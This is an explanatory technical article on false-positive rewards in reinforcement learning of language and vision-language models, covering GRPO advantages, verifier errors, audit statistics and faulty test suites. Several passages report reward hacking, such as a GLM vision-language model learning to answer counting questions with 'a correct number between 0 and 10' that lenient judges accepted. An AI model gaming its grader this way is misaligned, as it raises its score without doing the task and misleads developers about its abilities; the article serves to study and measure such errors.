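# False-positive rewards in reinforcement learning of language and vision-language models

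## What a false-positive reward is

A false-positive reward is a reward that a model receives for a wrong output during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it on large language models, which read and write text, and on vision-language models, which also take in images. The grader is usually a program or another model, because training needs far more scores than people could supply.

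*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of graders and reports that they both reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones. Answer-matching programs reject correct answers in an unexpected format, test suites accept faulty code, and researchers have got language-model judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon. When a grader accepts a wrong output, the training algorithm reinforces it just as it would a right one, because the score is its only information about quality.

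### How a model learns from rewards

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model receives a sum as its prompt and answers it several times. The attempts differ because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs. A *rollout* is one complete output, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

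A *verifier* then sets the reward for each rollout. For the sum, the verifier can be a short program that extracts the final number and compares it with the stored answer, 79.637. For a programming task, it can run the code against a suite of tests, and for an open question, it may be a second language model or a person. Finally, the algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make the tokens of well-rewarded rollouts more probable and those of poorly rewarded ones less probable. The loop repeats with other prompts.

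Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check of the output. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with making the approach popular. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million graded outputs in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The verifiers were simple. A rule matched the final answer in mathematics, and a compiler with prepared test cases checked competition code. Neither constrained the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use neural networks as graders for these tasks, partly because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

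DeepSeek's training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. Its predecessor needed a second large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt, or more exactly of the whole group. If the rewards in a group of $G$ rollouts have the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, a rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the *advantage*

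$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The advantage is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's reward is above or below its group's average. The update makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of rewards decided by coin flips, describes two details that matter for grading errors. First, if all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Second, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so the algorithm cannot separate a good step from a bad one. If a rollout gets the subtraction right and the addition wrong, both steps are reinforced or discouraged equally.

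GRPO limits the incentive to move a token's probability far from its previous value in one round, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Both constraints apply whether or not the verifier was right.

### The four cases

Many RLVR systems restrict the reward to 1 or 0 so that the policy has less to exploit, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An output can be right or wrong, and it can be rewarded or not, so there are four possible cases.

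| | Verifier gives the reward | Verifier refuses the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | true positive | false negative |
| **Output is wrong** | false positive | true negative |

The rows depend on a standard of correctness other than the training verifier. Egashira and colleagues write $V(x, y)$ for the reward that the training verifier gives to output $y$ on prompt $x$, and $V^*(x, y)$ for the reward that a hypothetical perfect verifier would give. A false positive in the strict sense is any output with $V = 1$ and $V^* = 0$. In practice, researchers replace $V^*$ with an *oracle verifier*, a check that they can run and are willing to treat as correct, such as exact arithmetic or a much larger test suite.

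Detecting false positives requires information beyond the training record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, compare two hypothetical worlds with the same verifier, starting model and training algorithm. Every accepted output is correct in one world, while some are wrong in the other. The rewards are identical, so the training records, including the gradients, have the same distribution. A monitor that uses only the training record therefore cannot tell the two worlds apart, and a rising reward curve is consistent with either.

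### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose the policy answers the sum above eight times. One rollout ends in the correct answer, 79.637, and another in 79.673, with two digits swapped. The other six are further off. A clean verifier rewards only the correct rollout, so the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38.

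If a more lenient verifier also accepts 79.673, the mean reward rises to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. Both rewarded rollouts then get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. The rollout with the swapped digits was mildly discouraged before and is now strongly encouraged. The correct rollout loses about a third of its advantage, although nothing about it has changed. The six remaining wrong answers are discouraged more strongly than before, so the group still provides a training signal, but that signal treats 79.637 and 79.673 as equally good.

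If none of the eight rollouts in the group is correct, a verifier without false positives would give each a reward of zero, so every advantage would also be zero. If the verifier wrongly rewards only 79.673, that incorrect answer receives the group's only positive advantage, +2.65.

| The group of eight | Right and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Not rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right, clean verifier | +2.65 | none | −0.38 |
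| One right, one false positive | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| None right, one false positive | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Seven right, one false positive | 0 | 0 | none |

In the last row, seven rollouts are correct and one is wrong. A clean verifier gives the wrong one an advantage of −2.65, which trains the policy away from it. A false positive makes all eight rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. This stops the policy from unlearning the mistake, although it doesn't reinforce it.

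When rewards are 0 or 1, these numbers follow from a formula. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts get the reward, each of them has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each of the others has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. (The figures use the standard deviation of the group itself; software that divides by $G-1$ instead gives slightly smaller ones.) A rare reward therefore carries a large advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes this effect for questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. Training therefore reinforces an individual false positive most strongly on hard questions, where few or no correct rollouts share the reward.

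### Four things close to a false positive

**Flawed positives.** A rollout can reach the correct answer, 79.637, through errors that cancel. For example, it can compute the subtraction as −661.129, which is 0.01 too low, and then make a second error when adding 740.756 that offsets the first. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a flawed positive as a rollout whose predicted answer equals the reference answer but which has at least one logically invalid step. For vision-language models, the term also covers a right answer based on a misread image, such as a correct total calculated from the wrong bars of a chart.

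Whether such a rollout counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Under Gupta and Joshi's definitions, a correct answer with flawed steps is a false positive if the intended reward is for valid reasoning. In the strict sense, a false positive is a rewarded rollout whose final result is wrong, and flawed positives are a separate category. The distinction matters in practice because a better answer-checker can remove strict false positives but will still accept flawed positives. Ding and colleagues abbreviate "flawed positive" as FP, which usually stands for "false positive", so a percentage of FPs in their paper is not comparable with one in most other papers.

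**Wrong answer keys.** If the stored answer to the sum is 76.937 instead of 79.637, the verifier can compare answers perfectly and still reward the wrong rollouts. A bad key causes grading errors in both directions, because rollouts that end in 79.637 now get no reward. If the policy never writes 76.937, the key produces no false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite a count that found 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems, to be wrong. An audit that uses the same key as its oracle will miss all the errors that key causes.

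Partial credit is not a false positive when the designer intends it. For questions with several correct options, *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for the full set and 0.2 for an incomplete selection with no wrong options. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received a separate reward for placing its reasoning between the prescribed tags. In the first example, a reward of 1 for an incomplete selection would be a false positive.

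Partial credit can still act like a false positive because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one incomplete answer in a group earns 0.2 and the other seven answers earn 0. The incomplete answer's advantage is +2.65, the same as if it were perfect and earned 1, because its reward, the group mean and the standard deviation are all five times smaller. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding partly correct outputs can hold training back when the starting model is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. Their results also give a reason not to define false positives as harmful. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model of training, that some reward errors have almost no effect, such as those on outputs the policy rarely produces, and that others can speed up learning.

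Reward hacking is a policy's learned tendency to raise its reward without doing the task. The policy learns it from false positives, which are single outputs that receive undeserved rewards. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a paper on two vision-language models, describes a case from a pilot experiment with a carelessly designed verifier. After more than 500 training iterations, the model would answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some of the language models acting as judges accepted this. The first such answer to earn a reward was a false positive. Once the policy produced them regularly, it was hacking the reward.

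Moya and colleagues use the words differently. They call every accepted wrong response a "hack", but for reward hacking they use a criterion that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022: expected reward rises from one policy to another while expected true performance falls. Suppose a verifier accepts half of a policy's outputs and a tenth of the accepted ones are wrong, so 45% of all outputs are right and accepted. After some training, it accepts 60%. If a tenth of those are wrong, false positives have risen from 5% to 6% of outputs, but correct outputs have risen to 54%, so the policy has improved and the criterion isn't met. If 30% of the accepted outputs are wrong instead, correct outputs have fallen to 42% while the reward has risen by ten points, which meets the criterion.

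For a verifier that never rejects a right output, Moya and colleagues put this into one inequality. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, with dots for their rates of change. Correctness falls while reward rises when

$$p\,\dot q > (1 - q)\,\dot p,$$

that is, when the policy loses more by shifting its accepted outputs towards wrong ones than it gains by getting more outputs accepted. False positives can thus persist through a whole training run without any reward hacking. Whether hacking develops depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn to reproduce.

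### Hard cases

A program is meant to return the largest number in a list. It starts with zero as its provisional maximum and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. It correctly returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but for −4, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list. If the test suite has no list made up only of negative numbers, the program passes every test and receives the full reward. This is a typical strict false positive. Every test is correct, but the program fails the task, which was to handle any list. If the problem statement had limited the input to non-negative numbers, the same program would be correct and would deserve its reward, so an auditor has to read the problem statement before declaring an error.

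These errors are systematic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment on training with faulty test suites, describes each one as a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task. The policy receives that reward every time it writes the program.

A lucky guess on a four-option question is not a false positive in the strict sense, because the letter is right and the verifier correctly accepts it. But the reward reinforces a rollout that did not solve the problem, which makes it a flawed positive. Lucky guesses can make up a large share of rewarded answers. If a policy solves 20% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, a quarter of the guesses are correct, which is another 20% of all questions. The verifier then rewards 40% of the answers, and half of those are guesses. With ten options, guesses would make up 29% of rewarded answers, and with two options,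 67%. The share also rises as the policy gets weaker. If it solves only 5% of four-option questions, more than four in five rewarded answers are lucky guesses.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, have a more general version of this calculation. They split the probability of a reward into a part that comes from correct reasoning and a "spurious" part that comes from incorrect reasoning. For a question with $n$ options, they model the chance that flawed reasoning still lands on the right one as

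$$(1 - \lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of blind guessing and $s$ is the model's leaning towards the right option for other poor reasons, above all because the alternatives are obviously silly. Blind guessing is the case $\lambda = 1$. More options shrink only the second term. Better wrong options shrink the first, and in their experiments on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that mattered more: well-chosen wrong options made even two-option questions usable for training. Other developers have been less patient with the format. Guo and colleagues name Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 as projects that threw multiple-choice questions out or rewrote them as open ones.

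The policy may not end up learning to guess. If one rollout in a group solves the question and seven guess, the solver is certain to get the reward and each guesser gets it only one time in four, so over many groups the updates favour solving. If all eight guess, about two of them will get an advantage of around +1.73 without solving the question. Open-ended questions do not completely remove the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that rewarding only the final answer makes guessing and then checking the guess a better policy than giving up, since an answer found by search earns the same reward as a derived one. The paper does not claim to prove that models come to guess and check for this reason.

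Numerical tolerance is the most awkward case, because the same rule can be right for one question and wrong for the next. The verifier in *ARS-VLM* (2026), built for problems shown in images, accepts a number within 0.001 of the reference or within 0.1% of its value, whichever allows more. That seems reasonable for a length read off a diagram, but for the sum above it would allow a deviation of about 0.08 and reward 79.673, the answer with the swapped digits. For whole numbers above 1,000, it would accept an answer that is off by one, which is harmless in an estimate but wrong in a count. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit found a similar fault in an existing mathematics checker, which passes off-by-one answers whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. The *ARS-VLM* rule can also be too strict, rejecting 9.8 when the reference is 9.81.

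An answer within tolerance is a false positive only if the question called for more precision than the verifier enforced. Egashira and colleagues could decide this easily because a sum of decimals has one exact value. They deliberately built a verifier that rewarded near misses and counted every one of them as a false positive. In other cases, the decision depends on the kind of task. The GLM developers found that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different answers when the task is to transcribe the text in a picture.

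### Vision-language models as pupils and as graders

The phrase "false-positive rewards in vision-language models" covers two arrangements that share little besides the type of model. In the first, the vision-language model is the policy. It receives a diagram and a question and writes an answer, which a rule or a judge compares with an answer key. Everything said so far about language models still applies, but the policy can also misread the picture. A right answer is weak evidence that it read the picture at all. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes models trained on geometry problems with a gray canvas in place of every image. When tested afterwards with the real images, they still showed roughly half of the usual training gain at 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion.

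In the other arrangement, the vision-language model is the verifier and the policy is an agent, such as a robot arm or a program that operates a computer. A rollout is a whole episode of actions. The vision-language model looks at camera frames or screenshots and decides whether the agent has done its task. A false positive is a failed episode that the model scores as a success. For example, a robot told to put a cup on a shelf might leave it in front of the shelf and still be scored as successful.

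The effect of a misperception depends on whether the model being trained or the model grading it makes the error. If a model in training misreads a pressure gauge and reports the wrong figure, a checker with the correct answer withholds the reward, so the training signal is accurate. But if an agent turns a valve to the wrong setting and the grading model misreads the gauge as showing the right pressure, it rewards the agent, which learns to turn the valve that way again.

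## How to measure how often it happens

Researchers measure how often a verifier gives false positives in two ways. The *false-positive rate* is the fraction of wrong outputs that the verifier rewards, and the *false-positive share* is the fraction of rewarded outputs that are wrong. Both have the same numerator, but their denominators can differ so much that one measure is more than ten times the other.

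### One verifier on easy and hard prompts

Suppose a verifier rewards every correct output and 5% of the wrong ones, and the policy answers a prompt 1,000 times. If the policy is right half the time, the verifier rewards all 500 correct answers and 25 of the 500 wrong ones, so wrong answers get 25 of 525 rewards, or about 5%. If the policy is right only 1% of the time, the same verifier rewards all 10 correct answers and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so wrong answers get about 50 of 60 rewards, or 83%.

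In general, let $a$ be the probability that the policy is right, $t$ the fraction of correct outputs that the verifier rewards and $f$ the false-positive rate. The false-positive share is

$$q = \frac{f(1-a)}{t\,a + f(1-a)}.$$

Epidemiologists call $1-q$ the positive predictive value of a diagnostic test, and machine-learning researchers usually call it precision. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the equivalent formula for diagnostic tests. The table shows the false-positive share for three verifiers that reward every correct output.

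| Policy is right | Share at a 1% rate | Share at a 5% rate | Share at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 50% of the time | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% of the time | 8% | 31% | 64% |
| 1% of the time | 50% | 83% | 95% |

False positives make up the largest share of rewarded outputs on hard prompts, where GRPO also reinforces each one most strongly. Rejecting correct outputs raises this share further. If a verifier with a 5% false-positive rate also rejected half of the correct answers, the share at 10% accuracy would rise from 31% to 47%.

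The share also changes during training even if the verifier doesn't. If a policy improves from 10% to 50% accuracy while the false-positive rate stays at 5%, the share falls from 31% to 5%, so a falling share is not evidence of a better verifier. If the share instead stayed at 31% as accuracy improved, the false-positive rate would have risen from 5% to about 45%.

Published figures often leave the denominator unclear. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write unit tests and reported a "False Acceptance Rate". In words, they describe it as the probability that the tests accept an invalid solution, which is the false-positive rate. Their formula divides by the number of accepted solutions, which makes it the false-positive share. It was 11.2% for one unit test by their model and 16.5% for 100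 of them combined by vote. The accuracy scores printed alongside are enough to work out the actual rates, which were about 7% and 18%. Measured by share, the vote looks about half again as error-prone as a single test; measured by rate, it is two and a half times as error-prone. (The vote was still the better classifier overall, because it accepted many more of the correct solutions.)

Other papers use a third or fourth denominator. The "exploit rate" in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers before training, counts false positives among all sampled outputs. For the verifier above, it would be 2.5% when the policy's accuracy is 50%. Audits of test suites sometimes count tasks instead. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which an attacker got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.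 A task-level figure like this rises with the attacker's effort and can't be converted into a rate or a share. Converting between the rate and the share is easy if the reader also knows the policy's accuracy and what fraction of correct outputs the verifier rewards.

### Finding the wrong outputs

The easiest rollouts to audit are the rewarded ones logged during a finished run. A researcher re-grades them with a stricter verifier, such as a larger test suite or a stronger judging model, and counts how many fail. Ding and colleagues did this for reasoning errors, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge. The fraction of rewarded rollouts that fail is the false-positive share. Calculating the false-positive rate, which is the fraction of wrong outputs that were rewarded, also requires grading the unrewarded rollouts to count all the wrong outputs.

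Re-grading with a second verifier misses any error that both verifiers share, including errors from a shared answer key. The second verifier also may not be stricter in every respect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the original tests and the larger suite shared no tests on 313 of 378 tasks, so a program could pass the larger suite and fail the original one. And if the second verifier rejects correct work, an auditor who doesn't check the rejection will wrongly count a false positive.

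A static audit makes the same comparison before the run, rather than after the policy has trained on the errors. The researcher samples several outputs per task from the untrained model, grades them with both verifiers and calculates a false-positive share for each task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* uses 16 samples per task, which requires one sampling pass and no training. The researcher can then repair the tasks with the highest shares before any wrong programs are rewarded.

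Static audits are weakest on hard tasks. If the untrained model passes a task once in 16 attempts, that task's estimate depends on a single program, and if it never passes, there is no estimate. Yet the base-rate table implies that these tasks have the highest shares of false positives. Rollouts from training later exposed false positives on 74 tasks that the static audit had classed as clean. The paper attributes these misses to too few samples.

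When no stricter verifier exists, for instance because the reward already comes from the best judging model available, experts can judge a random sample of outputs. They should not know which outputs got the reward, and they need written rules for borderline cases. They can estimate the share of false positives from a sample of rewarded outputs, and how many correct outputs the verifier rejects from a sample of unrewarded ones. This is expensive, the sample is small, and experts make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that checking code by hand was harder than expected: 8 of 24 verdicts in one trial audit depended on quirks of the test suites, and evidence overturned 6 of 20 verdicts in the next.

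Experts aren't needed for tasks where a program can compute the correct answer, such as the decimal sums of Egashira and colleagues. A program can also generate as many new problems as training needs, so the measurements don't come from problems the model has already practised on. The setup is less realistic, though, because the researchers planted the verifier's errors themselves, and they acknowledge that real verifiers may have several faults that interact. This method is good for studying how a known error affects training, but it doesn't measure how common such errors are in the verifiers that developers use.

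Researchers can also create outputs that should score low. They can take a correct solution and change a digit in the answer, delete a line of the program or, for a score that matches images with text, pair an instruction with pictures of a different task. The change is meant to make the output wrong, so nobody has to label it. The changed version still needs a check, since some changes, such as 79.637 to 79.6370, leave the answer correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many generated inputs to expose its faults. It compares the decisions of a buggy verifier with those of a strict one and looks for outputs that only the buggy one accepts.

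Testing a reward on manufactured errors gives a false-positive rate for those errors, which may not resemble the policy's own. Gupta and Joshi report a rate of only 2.0% for one reward model on synthetically corrupted answers, but a policy in training could still find kinds of wrong answers that the corruption procedure never generated. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* likewise warns that its finding of zero false positives applies only to the generated cases.

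### Measuring again as the policy changes

According to Gupta and Joshi, almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a verifier used during training grades outputs that keep changing. They cite a verifier without access to reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong outputs from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one. These figures compare different models and were not measured during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how far audits of fixed outputs understate the problem during training.

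The remedy is to log both the training reward and the oracle reward at every step. Egashira and colleagues graded each step's 256 training rollouts, four for each of 64 problems, with both the faulty verifier and exact arithmetic. This gave them both rewards and both error rates without generating extra outputs. The false-positive rate is constant by definition when errors are random, but it can change greatly during training when they are systematic. With a verifier that accepted near misses, it rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. A low initial rate did not reliably predict a good outcome.

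Per-step false-positive rates become noisier as the policy improves, because there are fewer wrong outputs in the denominator. At 20% accuracy, about 205 of 256 rollouts are wrong, and the estimate of a true 5% rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, only about 26 are wrong, and the standard error rises to over 4 points. Averaging over neighbouring steps reduces this noise. If running the oracle on every rollout is impractical, checking a random subset from each stage of training is better than checking many from one checkpoint.

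### Correcting for the detector's own errors

Unless the oracle is exact, whatever detects false positives will make mistakes as well. Call a rewarded rollout *flagged* if the detector judges it to be wrong. The detector's sensitivity is the fraction of truly wrong rollouts that it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of correct ones that it leaves alone. If $p$ is the fraction flagged, the corrected false-positive share is

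$$\hat q = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it by writing the number of positive tests as true cases detected plus healthy people misclassified, then solving for the total number of true cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same estimator to language-model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a separate set of labelled examples.

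Suppose a detector flags 300 of 1,000 rewarded rollouts, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The corrected share is

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.8 - 1}{0.9 + 0.8 - 1} = \frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.14.$$

The detector flags 300 of the 1,000 rollouts, but only about 143 of the 1,000 are wrong. It catches 129 of those 143 and also flags a fifth of the 857 correct ones, or 171. More than half of its flags are false alarms, so the base-rate effect applies to the auditor's detector too.

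The corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 20% at a specificity of 0.85 instead of 0.8, under 8% at 0.75, and zero at 0.7, where false alarms alone would account for all 300 flags. Any lower specificity gives a negative share, which means that the assumed sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed flags. Edwards and colleagues suggest that either the assumptions were wrong or the validation data don't carry over to the sample. Low specificity is a realistic worry for reasoning audits, since many of the judges that Ding and colleagues tested flagged harmless flaws such as unsimplified fractions.

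The denominator of the correction is the detector's Youden index, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. (Youden's index was introduced for diagnostic tests. For a verifier, it is the fraction of correct outputs rewarded minus the fraction of wrong outputs rewarded.) The index is 0.7 for the detector above. As the index approaches zero, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the estimate, and at zero the flags contain no information about the true share.

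Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose experts measured them on 100 rollouts known to be wrong and 100 known to be correct. By Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% interval for the corrected 14% runs from about 4% to 25%. Treating sensitivity and specificity as exact would give 10% to 18%, which is much too narrow. Over four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so in this case the best use of more expert time is to label more correct rollouts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes an adaptive way to divide the labelling effort to shorten the interval.

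A corrected rate can be very uncertain when the test's error rates come from a small sample, as a medical example shows. In a survey that Edwards and colleagues re-analyse, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

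The correction is harder to apply in training audits because it requires the detector's sensitivity on the rollouts being audited. Rewarded wrong rollouts have already passed one verifier, so they are probably harder to detect than ordinary wrong outputs. If the detector catches only 60% of them instead of 90%, the same 300 flags imply a true share of 25%, not 14%. Experts should therefore calibrate the detector on rewarded rollouts, preferably including some from late in training. Reusing one calibration across different models requires what *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls a judge-invariance assumption, and a policy after 400 steps of training is in effect a different model.

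One alternative, PPI++, starts from the error rate that experts find and uses the detector only to adjust it. Suppose experts find that 12% of a random sample of rewarded rollouts are wrong. The detector flags 27% of that sample but 30% of all rewarded rollouts, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too few errors. PPI++ adds a fraction of this 3-point difference to the experts' 12%, using the fraction that minimises the variance of the estimate. The estimate still rests on the expert labels if the detector is poor, but the labelled sample has to come from the same policy as the other rollouts.

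### What a small audit can rule out

Suppose experts check 200 independently drawn rewarded rollouts and find 10 wrong. The estimated share of wrong rollouts is 5%, with an exact 95% interval from about 2.4% to 9.0%. If they find none, the true share may still be above zero. A share of $q$ would produce 200 correct rollouts with probability $(1-q)^{200}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 1.5%, so the experts can rule out shares above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this upper limit, so ruling out a share above 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts with none wrong.

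(Some papers quote the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly higher, 1.8% for zero in 200. By that convention, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* calculates that zero false positives among four passing programs is compatible with a true share of 60%.)

If the policy is good, finding no false positives in an audit of rewarded rollouts is weak evidence that the false-positive rate is low. Suppose the 200 rollouts came from a policy that is right 90% of the time, and every correct output is rewarded. If 1.5% of rewarded rollouts were false positives, the grader would be rewarding about 14% of wrong outputs, because so few outputs are wrong. On prompts that the same policy solves only 10% of the time, a 14% rate would make more than half of the rewards undeserved. Auditors should sample hard prompts separately so that easy ones don't dominate.

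All of these intervals assume that rollouts are independent, but rollouts from one task face the same tests or answer key and often contain the same mistake. Eight programs that pass with the same bug provide little more evidence about the verifier than one does. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures within groups of eight rollouts, though they caution that shared prompt difficulty may explain part of it.

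A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective sample size. With $m$ rollouts per task and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For eight rollouts per task and a correlation of 0.53, the factor is 4.7. An audit of 200 rollouts from 25 tasks would carry about as much information as 42 independent rollouts, and finding no errors would rule out only error shares above roughly 7%. Checking one rollout from each of 200 tasks takes the same number of expert judgements and gives far more information.

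If the sample has several rollouts per task, the usual solution is a cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws as many tasks as the original sample had, at random with replacement, includes all the rollouts of each task drawn, and recalculates the share. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling single rollouts instead would treat repeats of the same mistake as independent, which can make the interval far too narrow. For an audit of 2,821 rollouts in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the task-level interval was 24 percentage points wide, while the ordinary binomial formula would have given less than 4.

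The bootstrap can also account for uncertainty in the detector's sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers make similar points. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the analysis resamples the 82 papers, draws a new sensitivity and specificity from their estimated distributions and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction. An auditor of rewards can do the same but resample tasks instead of papers. This method is also safer than the interval that Rogan and Gladen originally proposed, which relies on a normal approximation and is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

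If an audit finds no errors, a bootstrap can't give a useful upper bound on the error rate, because every resample will also contain no errors. A cautious auditor can instead count each task as a single observation. For 25 tasks without errors, this gives an upper bound of about 11%.

### Measures for groups and for whole runs

Under GRPO, the effect of a false positive depends on the other rollouts in its group, which an overall rate or share doesn't reflect. A more direct measure is the fraction of groups in which every rewarded rollout is wrong, counting only groups with at least one reward. In these groups, any positive advantage goes to wrong outputs.

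With groups of eight and the verifier with the 5% rate, two policies with 50% accuracy can both have a false-positive share just under 5%, yet false positives can affect their training very differently. The first policy solves every task half the time. It rarely produces a group with no correct rollout, so false positives account for all the rewards in only about 0.1% of its rewarded groups. The second policy always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. On the unsolved tasks, a third of the groups contain at least one false positive, and these make up 25% of all its rewarded groups. Every group from the solved tasks has eight equal rewards and contributes no advantage, so all of the positive advantage in this policy's training goes to wrong answers.

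The calculation assumes random errors. With natural errors in a test suite, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that every reward was a false positive in 12% to 14% of rewarded groups, depending on the model. To measure this share, researchers need a training log that keeps the group labels and an oracle verdict on every rewarded rollout, not just on a random sample of individual rollouts.

For a whole run, the usual measure is the gap between the average training reward and the average oracle reward on the same rollouts. With rewards of 0 and 1, and in the notation used above,

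$$\text{gap} = f(1-a) - (1-t)\,a.$$

The gap between the average verifier reward and the true accuracy equals the fraction of all outputs that are false positives minus the fraction that are false negatives. A small gap is not evidence of a good verifier, because the two kinds of error can cancel. For example, a verifier that misjudges 10% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones has a gap of zero when the policy is right half the time, +6 points when it is right 20% of the time, and −6 points when it is right 80% of the time. Both rewards must also be measured on the same rollouts, because comparing two separately trained models mixes the verifier's errors with any difference in what the models learned.

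How the gap changes over time is more informative. If both error rates are fixed, the gap must shrink as the policy improves. With a 5% false-positive rate and no false negatives, it falls from 4 points at 20% accuracy to half a point at 90%. If the gap widens while the oracle reward is rising, at least one error rate has changed. The widening may start late. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a logic checker in which the two rewards separated only from about step 250, so a check in the first hundred steps would have missed it.

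The gap between training reward and oracle reward can also widen for a harmless reason. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects correct answers in a certain format, and the policy learns to avoid that format. Those false negatives disappear, so the training reward rises relative to the oracle reward without any increase in false positives. Logging the false-positive and false-negative rates separately distinguishes this case from one in which the policy is learning to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

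## Wrong programs that pass their tests

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs in the suite, so a program that is wrong on other inputs can still earn the reward. The function below is meant to decide whether a year is a leap year, and it comes with three tests.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
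```

The function returns true for every multiple of four. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The function gets 1900 wrong, but no test covers a year like 1900. A function that returned true for every even year would also pass all three tests.

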